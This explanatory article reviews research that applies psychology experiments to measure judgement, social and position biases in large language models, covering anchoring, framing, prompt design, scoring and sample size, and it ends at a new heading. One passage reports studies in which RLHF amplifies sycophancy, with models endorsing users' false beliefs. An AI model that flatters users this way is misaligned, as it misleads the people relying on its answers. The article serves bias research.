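# Using cognitive science methods to detect and reduce bias in large language models

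## Why language models are tested with psychology experiments

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and people have begun to use them to make decisions as well as answer questions. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) mentions models that negotiate for a client, gather information for a loan and advise households on saving. Such decisions can go wrong in consistent ways. For example, an irrelevant number in the prompt (the text a user gives the model) may shift an estimate towards that number, or the name on an application may change the decision.

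Psychologists have studied errors like these in people for more than half a century. They can't watch a judgement form, and people are unreliable at reporting their own reasons, so they usually give one group a task, give another group a slightly different version, and compare the answers. In recent years researchers have run adapted versions of these experiments on language models. The method needs only inputs and outputs, so it works even on commercial models whose makers keep the internals secret.

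### How a model comes to give an answer

Development starts with pretraining. In the description given by the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the model processes billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections, or weights, to correct its mistakes. For text, a mistake is a wrong prediction of the next token, which is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but has not been specifically trained as an assistant.

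In post-training, developers train the base model further on chosen examples (supervised fine-tuning), reward outputs that people prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), and reward outputs they can verify as correct, such as working code or the answer to a maths problem. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps, called reasoning tokens, before they answer, which takes more computation each time someone uses the model.

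When the finished model answers, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Buchanan and Foster write the rule as

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

where $u_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $\tau$ is the temperature, a setting that controls randomness. Suppose only two answers are in play, A with a logit of 2 and B with a logit of 1. At a temperature of 1 the model picks A about 73% of the time, and at 0.5 about 88%. As the temperature approaches zero it picks A always. An answer is therefore a draw from a distribution. A researcher who wants to know a model's tendency either asks many times and counts, or sets the temperature to zero and sees only the favourite.

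Bias can enter at several points in this process, most obviously through the training text. *CogBias* (2026), a benchmark of judgement errors in language models, attributes the errors it measures to statistical correlations in the training data. A model can learn stereotypes in the same way, if writers repeatedly pair an occupation with one sex.

The people who rate answers are another source of bias. RLHF usually begins with raters comparing two responses. A separate reward model then learns to predict their preferences, and training pushes the language model towards responses with a high predicted reward. But a preference label records which response won and not why, as *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) points out, so the reward model can pick up tendencies that nobody meant to teach. One known example is favouring agreement with the user. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*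 (2026) describes an earlier analysis of human preference data in which responses that matched the user's views were more likely to win.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analysed how rewards that favour agreement affect sycophancy, meaning the endorsement of a user's false belief. In their idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the base model's probability of each response by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours higher rewards, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose a base model endorses a certain false belief 30% of the time, and endorsing it earns a reward one point higher than correcting it. The rate rises to about 54% when $\beta$ is 1 and about 76% when $\beta$ is 2. If correcting the belief earns more, the rate falls instead, and if the base model almost never endorses the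 belief, the rate hardly changes. In their computational experiments, though, rewards that favoured agreement were common.

The form of a question can also shift a model's answer, even when neither the training text nor the raters have given the model an opinion.

### Three kinds of bias

Judgement bias is a systematic departure from a stated standard of correct or consistent reasoning. A textbook example is anchoring, in which an estimate shifts toward a previously mentioned number. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of subjects and asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number it landed on. They then asked the subjects to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw a 10 and 45 in the group that saw a 65.

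Social bias means systematically associating different things with people, or making different decisions about them, because of the group they belong to. For example, a model has a social bias if it suggests a lower salary for the same CV when the name is a woman's, regardless of what the right salary would have been.

Response bias is a preference for an answer's position, label or form, regardless of its content. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models a multiple-choice exam of about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, with the right answer always in slot A, then always in B, and so on. When the prompt included five sample questions with answers but no reasoning, the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, fell by 56.9 percentage points when the right answer moved from A to B. When the samples included reasoning, its largest gap between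 slots was 5.5 points. The far larger GPT-5.2, given no examples, had a gap of only 3.6 points between its best and worst slots. Large models can still have a substantial position bias, however. In Chinese, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points even when instructed to work step by step. Models that generate long reasoning before they answer had almost no gap.

Biases also differ between models. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, a 2026 study of models that write multiple-choice questions, found that LLaMA models tended to place the correct answer at A, while Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tended to place it at B. Almost every model in the study underused D.

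Response bias matters here mostly because it can be mistaken for another kind of bias. If the safe investment is always option A, a model that tends to choose A will look cautious with money. This is a practical worry, since Buchanan and Foster found that moving an investment to a different place in the menu could change how much a model valued it. Researchers have to rule out response bias before reporting either of the other kinds.

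### Inferring a hidden process from behaviour

Tversky and Kahneman, two psychologists then at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argued that people judge uncertain matters with a few mental shortcuts, or heuristics, and that each shortcut leads to predictable errors, which are evidence that people are using it. People estimate how probable something is by how closely it resembles a type (representativeness), by how easily examples come to mind (availability), or by starting from an initial number and adjusting too little (anchoring). These shortcuts are useful most of the time. Tversky and Kahneman compared them to judging distance by how sharp an object looks. Nearer objects do look sharper, but people who rely on this rule overestimate distances when visibility is poor.

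In one of their experiments, subjects read short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers, and estimated the probability that each described an engineer. In one condition, they were told that the group had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers; in the other, the numbers were reversed. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a sketch describes an engineer equal the starting odds multiplied by a factor for how well the sketch fits an engineer rather than a lawyer. Because the sketches were the same in both conditions, that factor cancels, and the odds should have been (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.44, times as high in the first condition as in the second. The subjects gave essentially the same probabilities in both.

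Tversky and Kahneman could rule out that subjects had simply missed the proportions, because those who got no sketch correctly answered 0.7 and 0.3. In a third variation, subjects read about "Dick", a married man of 30 with high ability and motivation whose colleagues like him. This description doesn't help tell an engineer from a lawyer, yet subjects answered 0.5 in both conditions. Even an uninformative description was enough to make people ignore the base rate, as one would expect if they were judging by resemblance, which does not depend on how many engineers there are.

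Tversky and Kahneman inferred the shortcut from what changed people's answers and what did not, since nobody observed it directly. The strength of such an inference depends on which rival explanations the extra conditions rule out. The inference also needs a normative standard that determines which answers count as biased, which in this case was Bayes' rule.

### From human subjects to GPT-3

*Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2023) is the best-known early attempt to apply this approach to language models. Binz and Schulz, researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, treated OpenAI's GPT-3, a model from 2020, as a participant in a psychological experiment. They argued that ordinary benchmarks measure whether a model can solve a task, while psychologists design experiments to find out how someone solves it. They cited Clever Hans, a horse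 that appeared to do arithmetic in Berlin in the early 1900s. The scientist Oskar Pfungst needed years of systematic tests to prove that the horse was reacting to the people watching it.

Binz and Schulz first gave GPT-3 twelve vignettes, short hypothetical situations from famous studies. If the original offered only the right answer and the usual human mistake, they added a third option so that GPT-3 could fail in a way people do not. GPT-3 answered six correctly and made the usual human mistake in the other six. One vignette described Linda, an outspoken and politically active woman. GPT-3 rated "bank teller and active feminist" as more likely than "bank teller", which can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In a card puzzle, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the task is to choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has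 an even number on the other. GPT-3 correctly chose A and 7, while most people choose A and 4.

Small changes of wording undid much of this. When Binz and Schulz listed the same cards in the order 4, 7, A, K, GPT-3 chose A and K. They told it that 15% of a city's cabs are blue and 85% are green, then asked for the probability that the cab in an accident was black. It answered 20%. They also changed a well-known puzzle about the price of a bat and a ball to say that the bat costs a dollar more than the bat. GPT-3 still answered that the ball costs ten cents, the usual wrong answer to the original puzzle.

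So GPT-3's correct answer on the card task was poor evidence of logical reasoning, and its human-like mistakes were poor evidence of human-like shortcuts. The original vignettes may well have been in GPT-3's training text, a problem known as contamination, so Binz and Schulz also used a program to generate new tasks. On pairs of gambles that Kahneman and Tversky had used to expose six biases in people, GPT-3 showed three of the six. One was a framing effect, in which its preferences changed when the same choice was presented as a loss instead of a gain.

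In *Machine Psychology*, Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) turned such experiments into a general programme of the same name. It studies the relation between a model's inputs and outputs and leaves the internal workings to other methods. A researcher starts with a hypothesis that if the model has ability or representation X, it should show behaviour Y, and otherwise behaviour Z. Y may have some other cause, so the control condition is very important. A model that fails to show Y may still have X, just as a person who makes a mistake in an easy sum may still be able to add. Hagendorff and colleagues criticised much existing work, which often copied published tests word for word and relied on a handful of prompts.

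They also reported that the human-like biases of earlier models had largely disappeared from the newest ones. This might be because the newer models reasoned better, or because the tests had leaked into their training data. Both papers are now dated, because GPT-3 is several generations old and the 2024 review came before today's reasoning models.

More recent results suggest that bias has not simply faded, and that models can be biased in different ways from people. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 30 decision scenarios covering six judgement biases. Only anchoring shifted the models' answers in the same direction as people's. For four of the other five biases, the irrelevant change shifted all seven models' answers in the opposite direction, although with five scenarios per bias, only the reversed framing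 effect was statistically reliable. Extra reasoning tokens did not reliably reduce the size of the bias in any model. A test that looks only for the human mistake would miss these reversed effects.

### Four questions to keep apart

A headline such as "chatbots suffer from anchoring" runs together several claims that need different evidence.

1. Does the behaviour occur? This takes a comparison between prompts that differ only in the feature under test, with enough repetitions and enough different scenarios to rule out chance and response bias.

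2. What process produces it? The same answer can come from a shortcut, a memorised text or a liking for option A. *CogBias* uses "cognitive bias" only for a pattern of behaviour that resembles the human one, with no claim that the process behind it is the same.

3. Which training stage put it there? Only a comparison of models before and after a given stage can settle this, and guessing is risky. Kraishan cites one study in which intuitive errors weakened or vanished between earlier GPT models and ChatGPT, and another in which training on instructions introduced biases that the base model had lacked.

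4. What reduces it? A remedy can work while its mechanism stays unknown. Kraishan added one line to the anchoring prompts, telling the model to restate every number before it answered, and anchoring fell in all five scenarios. With so few scenarios the result just missed statistical significance (p = .057). Even a firm result would leave open whether the anchoring had come from the training text or from the raters.

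## Deciding what counts as bias and building a fair comparison

A model can give different answers to two prompts without being biased. For example, it may recommend a smaller loan after learning that the applicant has lost a job, because that information is relevant. Researchers therefore have to choose a normative standard before running a test. The four used in research on language models are truth, consistency, equal treatment and comparison with humans. The same answer can meet one standard and fail another, so readers need to know which one the researcher used to interpret a report of bias.

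### Four standards

Truth is the easiest standard to apply, as long as someone can compute the right answer. *CogBias* uses only tasks of this kind and counts only systematic, reproducible errors. Bayes' rule gives the answer to the puzzle of the engineers and lawyers, and elementary logic gives the answer to the one about Linda. But no formula gives the right advertising budget or the right amount of caution with money. *Behavioral Economics of AI*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, separates tasks about beliefs from tasks about preferences. Large advanced models often answered the belief tasks rationally, but on the preference tasks, which may have no right answer, models became more human-like as they grew larger or more advanced.

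A true answer can also violate another norm. Suppose nine in ten of a hospital's surgeons are men and nine in ten of its nurses are women. If a surgeon and a nurse leave the operating theatre, and one is a man and the other a woman, the odds that the man is the surgeon are 81 to 1, yet someone who says so may seem prejudiced. Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet two versions of a Bayesian task, and also asked them to rate the competence and morality of a hypothetical person who had given the Bayesian answer. The models did about as well as people on the task, but they condemned the person for reasoning by Bayes' rule more strongly than people do. A test of accuracy alone would have missed this conflict.

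When nobody can compute a right answer, researchers can still test whether a model gives the same answer when the same facts are worded differently. The framing effect is a failure of this kind of consistency. The test has two weaknesses. First, a model that always picks the first option can be perfectly consistent. Second, a change of wording sometimes adds information. If a colleague asks whether you will spend more than 87% of the budget on one campaign, you might reasonably infer that 87% is a sensible figure. Tversky and Kahneman avoided this problem by using a wheel of fortune to produce the anchor, which made the number plainly irrelevant. An anchoring prompt without such a device partly tests whether the model infers something useful from the number.

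Equal treatment is the usual standard for social bias. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) presented 12 CVs, 12 credit files and 12 emergency-room cases, each under 40 names chosen to suggest a race and a sex. Only the name differed, so a consistent gap in the ratings would be a bias. The standard is misleading when group membership is relevant to the question. For example, a doctor should not give men and women the same advice about prostate screening.

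A model can also pass a test of equal treatment that shows nothing about whether it is fair. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked five models to rank four copies of one application under names of different races, the models tied them every time. The models also tied every set of candidates who differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties didn't show anything about race in particular. Vohra and Ravikiran instead based their ranking results on sets of applications that varied in quality, and gave each race an equal share of the strong applications, the weak ones and the places in the list.

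A human comparison is the right standard when a model stands in for people, as when a researcher uses it to simulate survey participants. In that role, its answers can be too rational. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reviews replications in which effects in models correlated moderately to strongly with those in people, but were larger on average. Several studies also found that models' answers varied less than people's.

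Resemblance to people does not work as a standard of good judgement. Given the uninformative sketch of "Dick" and a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, a model that puts the probability that he is an engineer at 0.5 makes a human-like mistake. The correct answer is 0.7, which most people do not give. Models can also make mistakes that people usually don't. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, gave seven models tasks from cognitive psychology and found that their mistakes often differed from the usual human ones. None of the four standards shows that a departure from it does harm, and some biases may be useful.

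### Writing the control and treatment prompts

After choosing a standard, the researcher writes a control prompt and a treatment prompt. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) did this on a large scale in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, giving 20 models a set of 30,000 tests for 30 judgement biases.

Each bias has a pair of handwritten templates. Both anchoring templates describe a manager who has to allocate a resource, and both ask what share should go to one purpose, with choices from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. The only difference is that the treatment template first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than a certain percentage.

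Malberg and colleagues then used GPT-4o to write the details. For each of 25 industry groups, the model named eight management jobs and generated a decision for each job. This produced 200 scenarios, such as a marketing manager at a telecommunications company launching a service package on social media. GPT-4o filled the gaps in the control template, and the program copied the same words into the matching gaps of the treatment template to keep the two prompts consistent. The instructions for the anchoring gaps forbade numbers, since a stray number could act as a second anchor. A separate generator supplied the intended anchor, which was 87 for the marketing manager. There were five versions of every scenario for every bias, 30,000 in total.

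Malberg and colleagues checked 300 of the tests by hand and found three with flaws that could affect the logic. That is a low rate for machine-written material. Newly written scenarios are also harder for a model to answer from memory than scenarios from a famous experiment.

Even a well-matched pair of prompts can give a false result if the two groups appear with different material. Vohra and Ravikiran ran into this when they reworded their instructions for a subset of the CVs. The new wording seemed to bias the models against applicants with Black names, with a raw change of −0.32 on a five-point scale. But the applications with Black names in that subset were weaker, averaging 2.96 under the original wording against 3.39 for the others. When they compared ratings of the same applications, the change shrank to −0.01.

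### Option order, labels and wording

The labels and order of answer options can make a model appear to have moral convictions. In the Moral Machine experiment, people chose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Takemoto gave language models similar dilemmas, with the options labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2", and reported that the models shared several human preferences, such as saving people over pets. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated Takemoto's experiment with 50,000 dilemmas on LLaMa2-7B-chat, a small model from 2023, and got practically the same result. When they changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", the model almost always chose (B) or gave no usable answer, and nearly all of its apparent preferences reversed.

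In a balanced set of dilemmas, (B) favours the old as often as the young, so a model that always chooses (B) should show no preferences. Oh and Demberg found that the actual set was not balanced. The options favouring the old and the larger group were each Case 1 about three times as often as Case 2. In dilemmas between passengers and pedestrians, the same side was always in Case 1. This imbalance made a habit of picking one label look like a set of values.

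Oh and Demberg rebuilt the dilemmas so that each feature appeared equally often in both positions. One version of OLMo, an open model, chose Case 2 in 99% of the balanced dilemmas and showed almost no preference on many features. The researchers then compared four other models' answers to the original prompt with their answers to altered prompts. The first four rows of the table show the share of answers that changed.

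| Alteration | LLaMa2-7B | Mistral-7B | LLaMa3-8B | LLaMa3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "(A)/(B)" in place of "Case 1/Case 2" | 53% | 38% | 36% | 20% |
| Labels swapped | 65% | 10% | 39% | 37% |
| Scenarios swapped | 52% | 78% | 43% | 19% |
| Final instruction turned into a question | 69% | 9% | 30% | 11% |
| *Same answer to all 16 prompts* | 0% | 0.01% | 1.3% | 12.6% |

Some of these changes are probably chance, though chance can't explain LLaMa2's swing to (B). Oh and Demberg ran the models at a temperature of 0.6, so answers can vary between runs of the same prompt. A model that picks one of two options 80% of the time will give different answers in two runs 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). The same caution applies to *Is General-Purpose AI Reasoning Sensitive to Data-Induced Cognitive Biases?* (2025), which measures bias in software-engineering tasks by counting how often a decision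 changes between a biased and an unbiased description. A study that counts changed answers should also run the unaltered prompt twice to measure how many answers change by chance.

Oh and Demberg's conclusion that the models can't reason morally about such dilemmas fits the small models better than the largest, LLaMa3.1-70B. For each feature, they took the dilemmas whose two options differed only in that feature and checked whether a model gave the same answer to three prompts: the original, an altered version, and the altered version with (A)/(B) labels. When the choice was between people and pets, LLaMa3.1-70B's three answers disagreed in 16% of dilemmas on average. When it was between men and women, they disagreed in 70%, close to the 75% expected if the model had answered at random. So the model had a fairly stable preference for people over pets, but little or no preference between men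 and women.

All of these models are old. In the five 2026 models that Vohra and Ravikiran tested, two rewordings of the instructions made no detectable difference, but the order of the candidates still did. The first-listed of four candidates gained 0.11 places in the ranking, about twice the largest demographic effect on the same measure, although the data could not establish that the position effect was really larger.

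The usual remedy is to vary the order of the options. Malberg and colleagues reversed it in a random half of their tests. If the budget allows, running every item in both orders is better because it makes the balance exact. However, a model that always picks the first option will then choose each answer 50% of the time. This correctly shows no preference between the answers, but the researcher can't tell from it what the model would choose if its answers depended on the content.

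Researchers should also rotate several sets of labels and choose ones that suggest as little as possible, since "Case 1" suggests a ranking and "(A)" looks like an exam. *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models* reports that GPT could judge an arbitrarily labelled "Set B" to be the closer match to "Set A" in 80% or more of cases because of how the prompt was built. It also argues that no prompt is neutral. If so, researchers should average results over many wordings instead of looking for a perfect one.

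### Refusals and unreadable answers

Models sometimes refuse to choose, as when LLaMa2 replied that it could not because both cases involved deaths. Oh and Demberg thought this a good response in principle, but they had to leave it out of the preference scores. Leaving out refusals can distort the comparison when a model refuses one prompt more often than the other. Suppose a model approves 60 of 100 loan applications under one name and declines 40. Under another name it approves 60, declines 20 and refuses to decide on 20. The approval rate is 60% for both names when all applications are counted, but leaving out the refusals raises the second rate to 75%.

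A researcher should therefore record refusals, unreadable answers and valid choices separately for each prompt. They should also check whether the treatment changes the refusal rate, because that change may itself be the bias. Unreadable answers usually mean that the model did not follow the format. In Malberg and colleagues' tests, the smallest Llama model did not choose an option in 33% of cases. It also had surprisingly low bias scores, which probably reflect poor reasoning more than fairness.

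Forcing a model to answer creates other problems. Oh and Demberg added an instruction never to start a response with "I", to prevent refusals such as "I cannot choose". LLaMa2 then changed its choice in 87% of dilemmas. Vohra and Ravikiran let models declare ties to avoid a similar problem. A model that has to rank identical applications can only do so arbitrarily, and their position is then the only thing likely to have a systematic effect on the ranking.

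### Turning the difference into a score

To compare biases measured on different scales, Malberg and colleagues converted each pair of answers into a number between −1 and 1:

$$m = \frac{k\,\left(|a_1-y_1| - |a_2-y_2|\right)}{\max\left(|a_1-y_1|,\ |a_2-y_2|\right)}$$

Here $a_1$ is the control answer, $a_2$ is the treatment answer, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are their reference values. The factor $k$ is 1 or −1 and keeps the sign consistent when the order of the options varies. Suppose both reference values are an anchor of 87. If the model answers 40 without the anchor and 60 with it, the distances from the anchor are 47 and 27, and the score is 20/47, or about 0.43. In most of the tests the reference values are zero, and the formula reduces to $k(a_1-a_2)/\max(a_1,a_2)$.

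Dividing by the larger number keeps the score within bounds, but it also gives the same shift a larger score at the bottom of the scale. In the simpler formula, a shift between 0% and 10% gives a score of magnitude 1, while a shift between 90% and 100% gives 0.1. An average score therefore depends partly on where a model's answers fall on the scale.

Malberg and colleagues found each of the 30 biases in at least some of the 20 models. Most scores were positive, meaning the models erred in the same direction as people. The average was 0.41 for the framing effect and 0.39 for anchoring. The highest average, 0.54, was for information bias, the pursuit of more information even when it can't affect the decision. Two biases had strongly negative scores, including status-quo bias, where models tended to prefer change. Bias had no clear relation to a model's size or general ability.

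*The Bias is in the Details* (2025), a larger benchmark with 45 models, did find that bigger models tended to be less susceptible. It measured how often a model gave the answer the bias predicts, and the average ranged from 17.8% to 57.3%. The two benchmarks used different models and measures, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

Malberg and colleagues also included a program that chose options at random. Its average score was about zero, as it should be, because its positive and negative scores cancelled out. But when they averaged the scores without their signs, the random program scored 0.54, while the 20 models scored between 0.32 and 0.41. The formula gives about 0.5 for random choices because two random numbers differ on average by about half of the larger one. The unsigned average therefore mixes bias with inconsistency, so ranking the models by it, as Malberg and colleagues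 also do, does not show which is most biased.

### How many wordings to write

Malberg and colleagues took one answer to each prompt at a temperature of zero. Wadi and Fredette argue in *A Monte-Carlo Sampling Framework For Reliable Evaluation of Large Language Models* that a single sample is not enough. Repeated sampling deals with the randomness in a model's answers, but it cannot reveal that a particular wording is unusual.

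de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, built a tool called CognitivEval that helps to separate the two sources of error. It combines three paraphrases of the instructions with ten formats that differ in punctuation, spacing and capital letters, which makes 30 versions of each prompt. It also records both the model's answer and the probability the model gave to the correct answer. For a one-word answer, reading the probability directly removes the luck of the draw, so any remaining difference between versions comes from the wording or format. This requires access to the model's internal scores, and de Langis and colleagues tested only open models.

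In one task, models had to respond to the middle letter of a string and ignore the letters around it. Six models were almost perfect when the surrounding letters called for the same response as the middle one. When the surrounding letters called for the other response, accuracy fell to roughly 40–60%. Even when the models answered these conflicting strings correctly, they tended to give the correct answer a lower probability, which would not show up in a count of right answers.

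Each of these models answered 960 prompts, but the prompts came from 32 strings in 30 versions, so the answers were not 960 independent pieces of evidence. The size of this problem is easy to calculate. Suppose a researcher writes 10 wordings of a question and collects 50 answers to each. Answers to the same wording tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between them is $\rho$ and each wording has $n$ answers, the variance of the overall average is larger than it would be for independent answers by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

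$$1 + (n-1)\rho$$

With a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, so the 500 answers provide about as much information as 500/15.7, or about 32, independent ones. If the model chooses an option about half the time, the 95% margin of error is about 17 percentage points, instead of the 4 that 500 independent answers would give.

Collecting more answers to the same 10 wordings hardly helps. With 100 answers each, the effective sample rises from 32 to 33, and it can never exceed 10/0.3, or about 33. Spreading the same 500 answers over more wordings helps a great deal:

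| Wordings | Answers to each | Design effect | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 15.7 | 32 |
| 25 | 20 | 6.7 | 75 |
| 50 | 10 | 3.7 | 135 |
| 100 | 5 | 2.2 | 227 |
| 500 | 1 | 1.0 | 500 |

So the researcher should write many wordings and sample each a few times. At this correlation, 40 wordings with 7 answers each, or 280 answers in total, give an effective sample of 100. With 30 wordings, the effective sample would stay below 100 no matter how many answers the researcher collected.

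The 0.3 is only an example, and a researcher should estimate the correlation from a pilot run. At a temperature of zero, the correlation is close to 1, so repeating a prompt adds almost no information. If the control and treatment prompts use the same set of wordings, any effect that a wording has on both cancels out. The precision of the comparison then depends on how much the difference between control and treatment varies from one wording to another, which may be less than the responses themselves vary. *BiAxisBias* (2026) tests how far a small set of prompts can mislead by repeatedly drawing small audits from a collection of 360 templates and comparing each result with the result for the whole collection.

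The same applies to scenarios. Vohra and Ravikiran made 40,726 requests but had only 12 applications in each field. Their regression gave each application and each name its own baseline, so that repeated judgements of one CV did not count as independent evidence. Even so, 12 CVs per field is a small sample of those an employer might see.

### Fixing the hypothesis in advance

Choices about wording, order, scoring and how to treat refusals give a researcher many chances to find a difference by accident. In 36 comparisons where no real difference exists, about two will look significant on average at the usual 5% threshold. Researchers can guard against this by writing down the main hypothesis, the measure and the rules for leaving out answers before collecting any data.

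Vohra and Ravikiran chose their tests in advance when they checked a claim from an earlier study of charitable aid. In that study, models favoured minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time, but penalised some of them when they ranked requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran's main test was whether the gap between Black and white applicants reversed in the same way in hiring, and it did not. They also planned 36 comparisons across hiring, lending and medical triage, and none was significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

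A result like this could also come from a test too weak to detect anything, so Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings. They measured a planted gap of 0.50 places as 0.48 and a gap of 0.10 as 0.08, but the margin of error for the smaller gap included zero. The test could detect large disparities, but it could not reliably detect ones as small as those in the earlier study, where the largest was a ranking penalty of 0.067 places.

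The researchers decided to collect more rankings after seeing the first hiring result, so they reported the additional rankings separately. With the extra data, they could rule out a penalty of more than 0.052 places for Black applicants in hiring. In lending and triage, a penalty as large as 0.067 places remained possible.

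## Testing whether wording changes the decision

A framing task tests whether a choice stays the same when the wording changes. Both versions must describe the same decision, which is hard to ensure because rewording can also change the facts, the action or what "yes" means.

### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman published the best-known framing task in 1981. An outbreak threatens 600 people, and there are two programmes to choose from.

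| Version | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | 200 people are saved | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is |
| Loss | 400 people die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die |

If 200 of the 600 are saved, the other 400 die, so the two sure options are the same. The two gambles are also the same, and each saves 200 people on average (1/3 × 600). Someone may reasonably prefer the sure option or the gamble, but should prefer the same one in both versions. In practice, people tend to take the sure option in the gain version and the gamble in the loss version.

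Kahneman and Tversky explain this reversal with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each extra unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before. For example, suppose that saving $n$ people has a value of $\sqrt{n}$ and losing $n$ people has a value of $-\sqrt{n}$. In the gain version, the sure option is worth $\sqrt{200}$, or 14.1, and the gamble is worth a third of $\sqrt{600}$, or 8.2. In the loss version, the sure option is worth $-\sqrt{400}$, or −20, and the gamble is worth two thirds of $-\sqrt{600}$, or −16.3. This rule therefore favours the sure option in the gain version and the gamble in the loss version.

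Psychologists call this risky-choice framing. Attribute framing describes one thing in positive or negative terms, such as an operation with 90% survival or 10% mortality. There is no gamble to accept or avoid, so a theory of risk-taking does not explain the effect. Goal framing stresses either the benefit of doing something or what is lost by not doing it. *CogBias* cites research in which health messages worded as gains promoted prevention, while those worded as losses promoted tests to detect disease. A model could be sensitive to one kind of framing and not another, so researchers should state which kind they tested.

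### Framing in recent models

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested the disease problem and three similar ones about a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. In their first set, the disease and fund problems were worded as gains, and the storm and wildfire problems as losses. Any difference between gain and loss wording could therefore have come from the topics, so they added a version of each problem with the opposite wording. Six models answered every version 30 times without reasoning first.

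| Model | Sure option, gain wording | Sure option, loss wording | Gap in points | Gap after reading up to four cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 7 |

All six models shifted strongly in the same direction as people do. The last column comes from runs in which a model could first read up to four cards with more facts about the options, such as cost, timing and the worst case. The gap shrank in every model except GPT-4o-mini, but this could have happened even if wording mattered as much as before, because most of the cards counted against the gamble. The models already took the sure option nearly every time under gain wording, so an extra reason for caution could raise that rate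 only under loss wording.

Chandramouli and Gernand also tested 198 students. Their gap was 19 points when they had opened at most one card, which is smaller than any model's gap without cards. But the students saw only the first set of problems, always with the gains first, so topic and order could explain some of the difference.

None of the six models reasoned before answering, which may matter a great deal. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people choices between gambles. Wording the choices as gains or losses made little difference to reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were more sensitive to this wording than people were.

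However, the measure of consistency in this study was

$$1 - \text{average of } \left|p_{\text{gain}} - (1 - p_{\text{loss}})\right|$$

where $p$ is how often a model picks a given option. A model gets a perfect score if it always switches options between the two versions. This makes sense if the loss version turns every win into a loss of the same size, because an agent that maximises its expected payoff should then switch. But a cautious agent that takes the safer option both times would get the lowest possible score. In the disease problem, where the outcomes stay the same, choosing the safe option twice is perfectly consistent. Some of the difference between the two groups of models may therefore reflect their attitude to risk.

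Wording can change the advice that reasoning models give. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 decision scenarios about health, money, education or careers, and legal or consumer rights. They gave each scenario a 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% chance of a good outcome and worded it as either the chance of success or the chance of not succeeding, such as "an 80% chance of success" or "a 20% chance of not succeeding". They then asked seven models to recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

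The recommendation changed with the wording in 32.4% of cases, but it flipped between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63%. The most common change was from an uncertain answer under gain wording to "no" under loss wording. A test that allowed only "yes" and "no" could have shown a very different rate. In a follow-up with three of the models, answers to the two wordings differed substantially more often than repeated answers to the same wording, so the changes were not just chance.

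GPT-5 changed its recommendation in 33.4% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 32.6%, although Ge and colleagues had found Gemini 2.5 Pro and other reasoning models insensitive to framing. The most likely reason for the discrepancy is the difference in tasks. A model can calculate the expected payoff of a gamble, but it can't calculate whether a 40% chance of success is good enough to justify a treatment.

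Kraishan's seven models shifted in the opposite direction from people, so even the direction of the effect is not settled. The disease problem is also famous, so a model might show the expected effect only when the prompt names the experiment.

### When a shift is not an error

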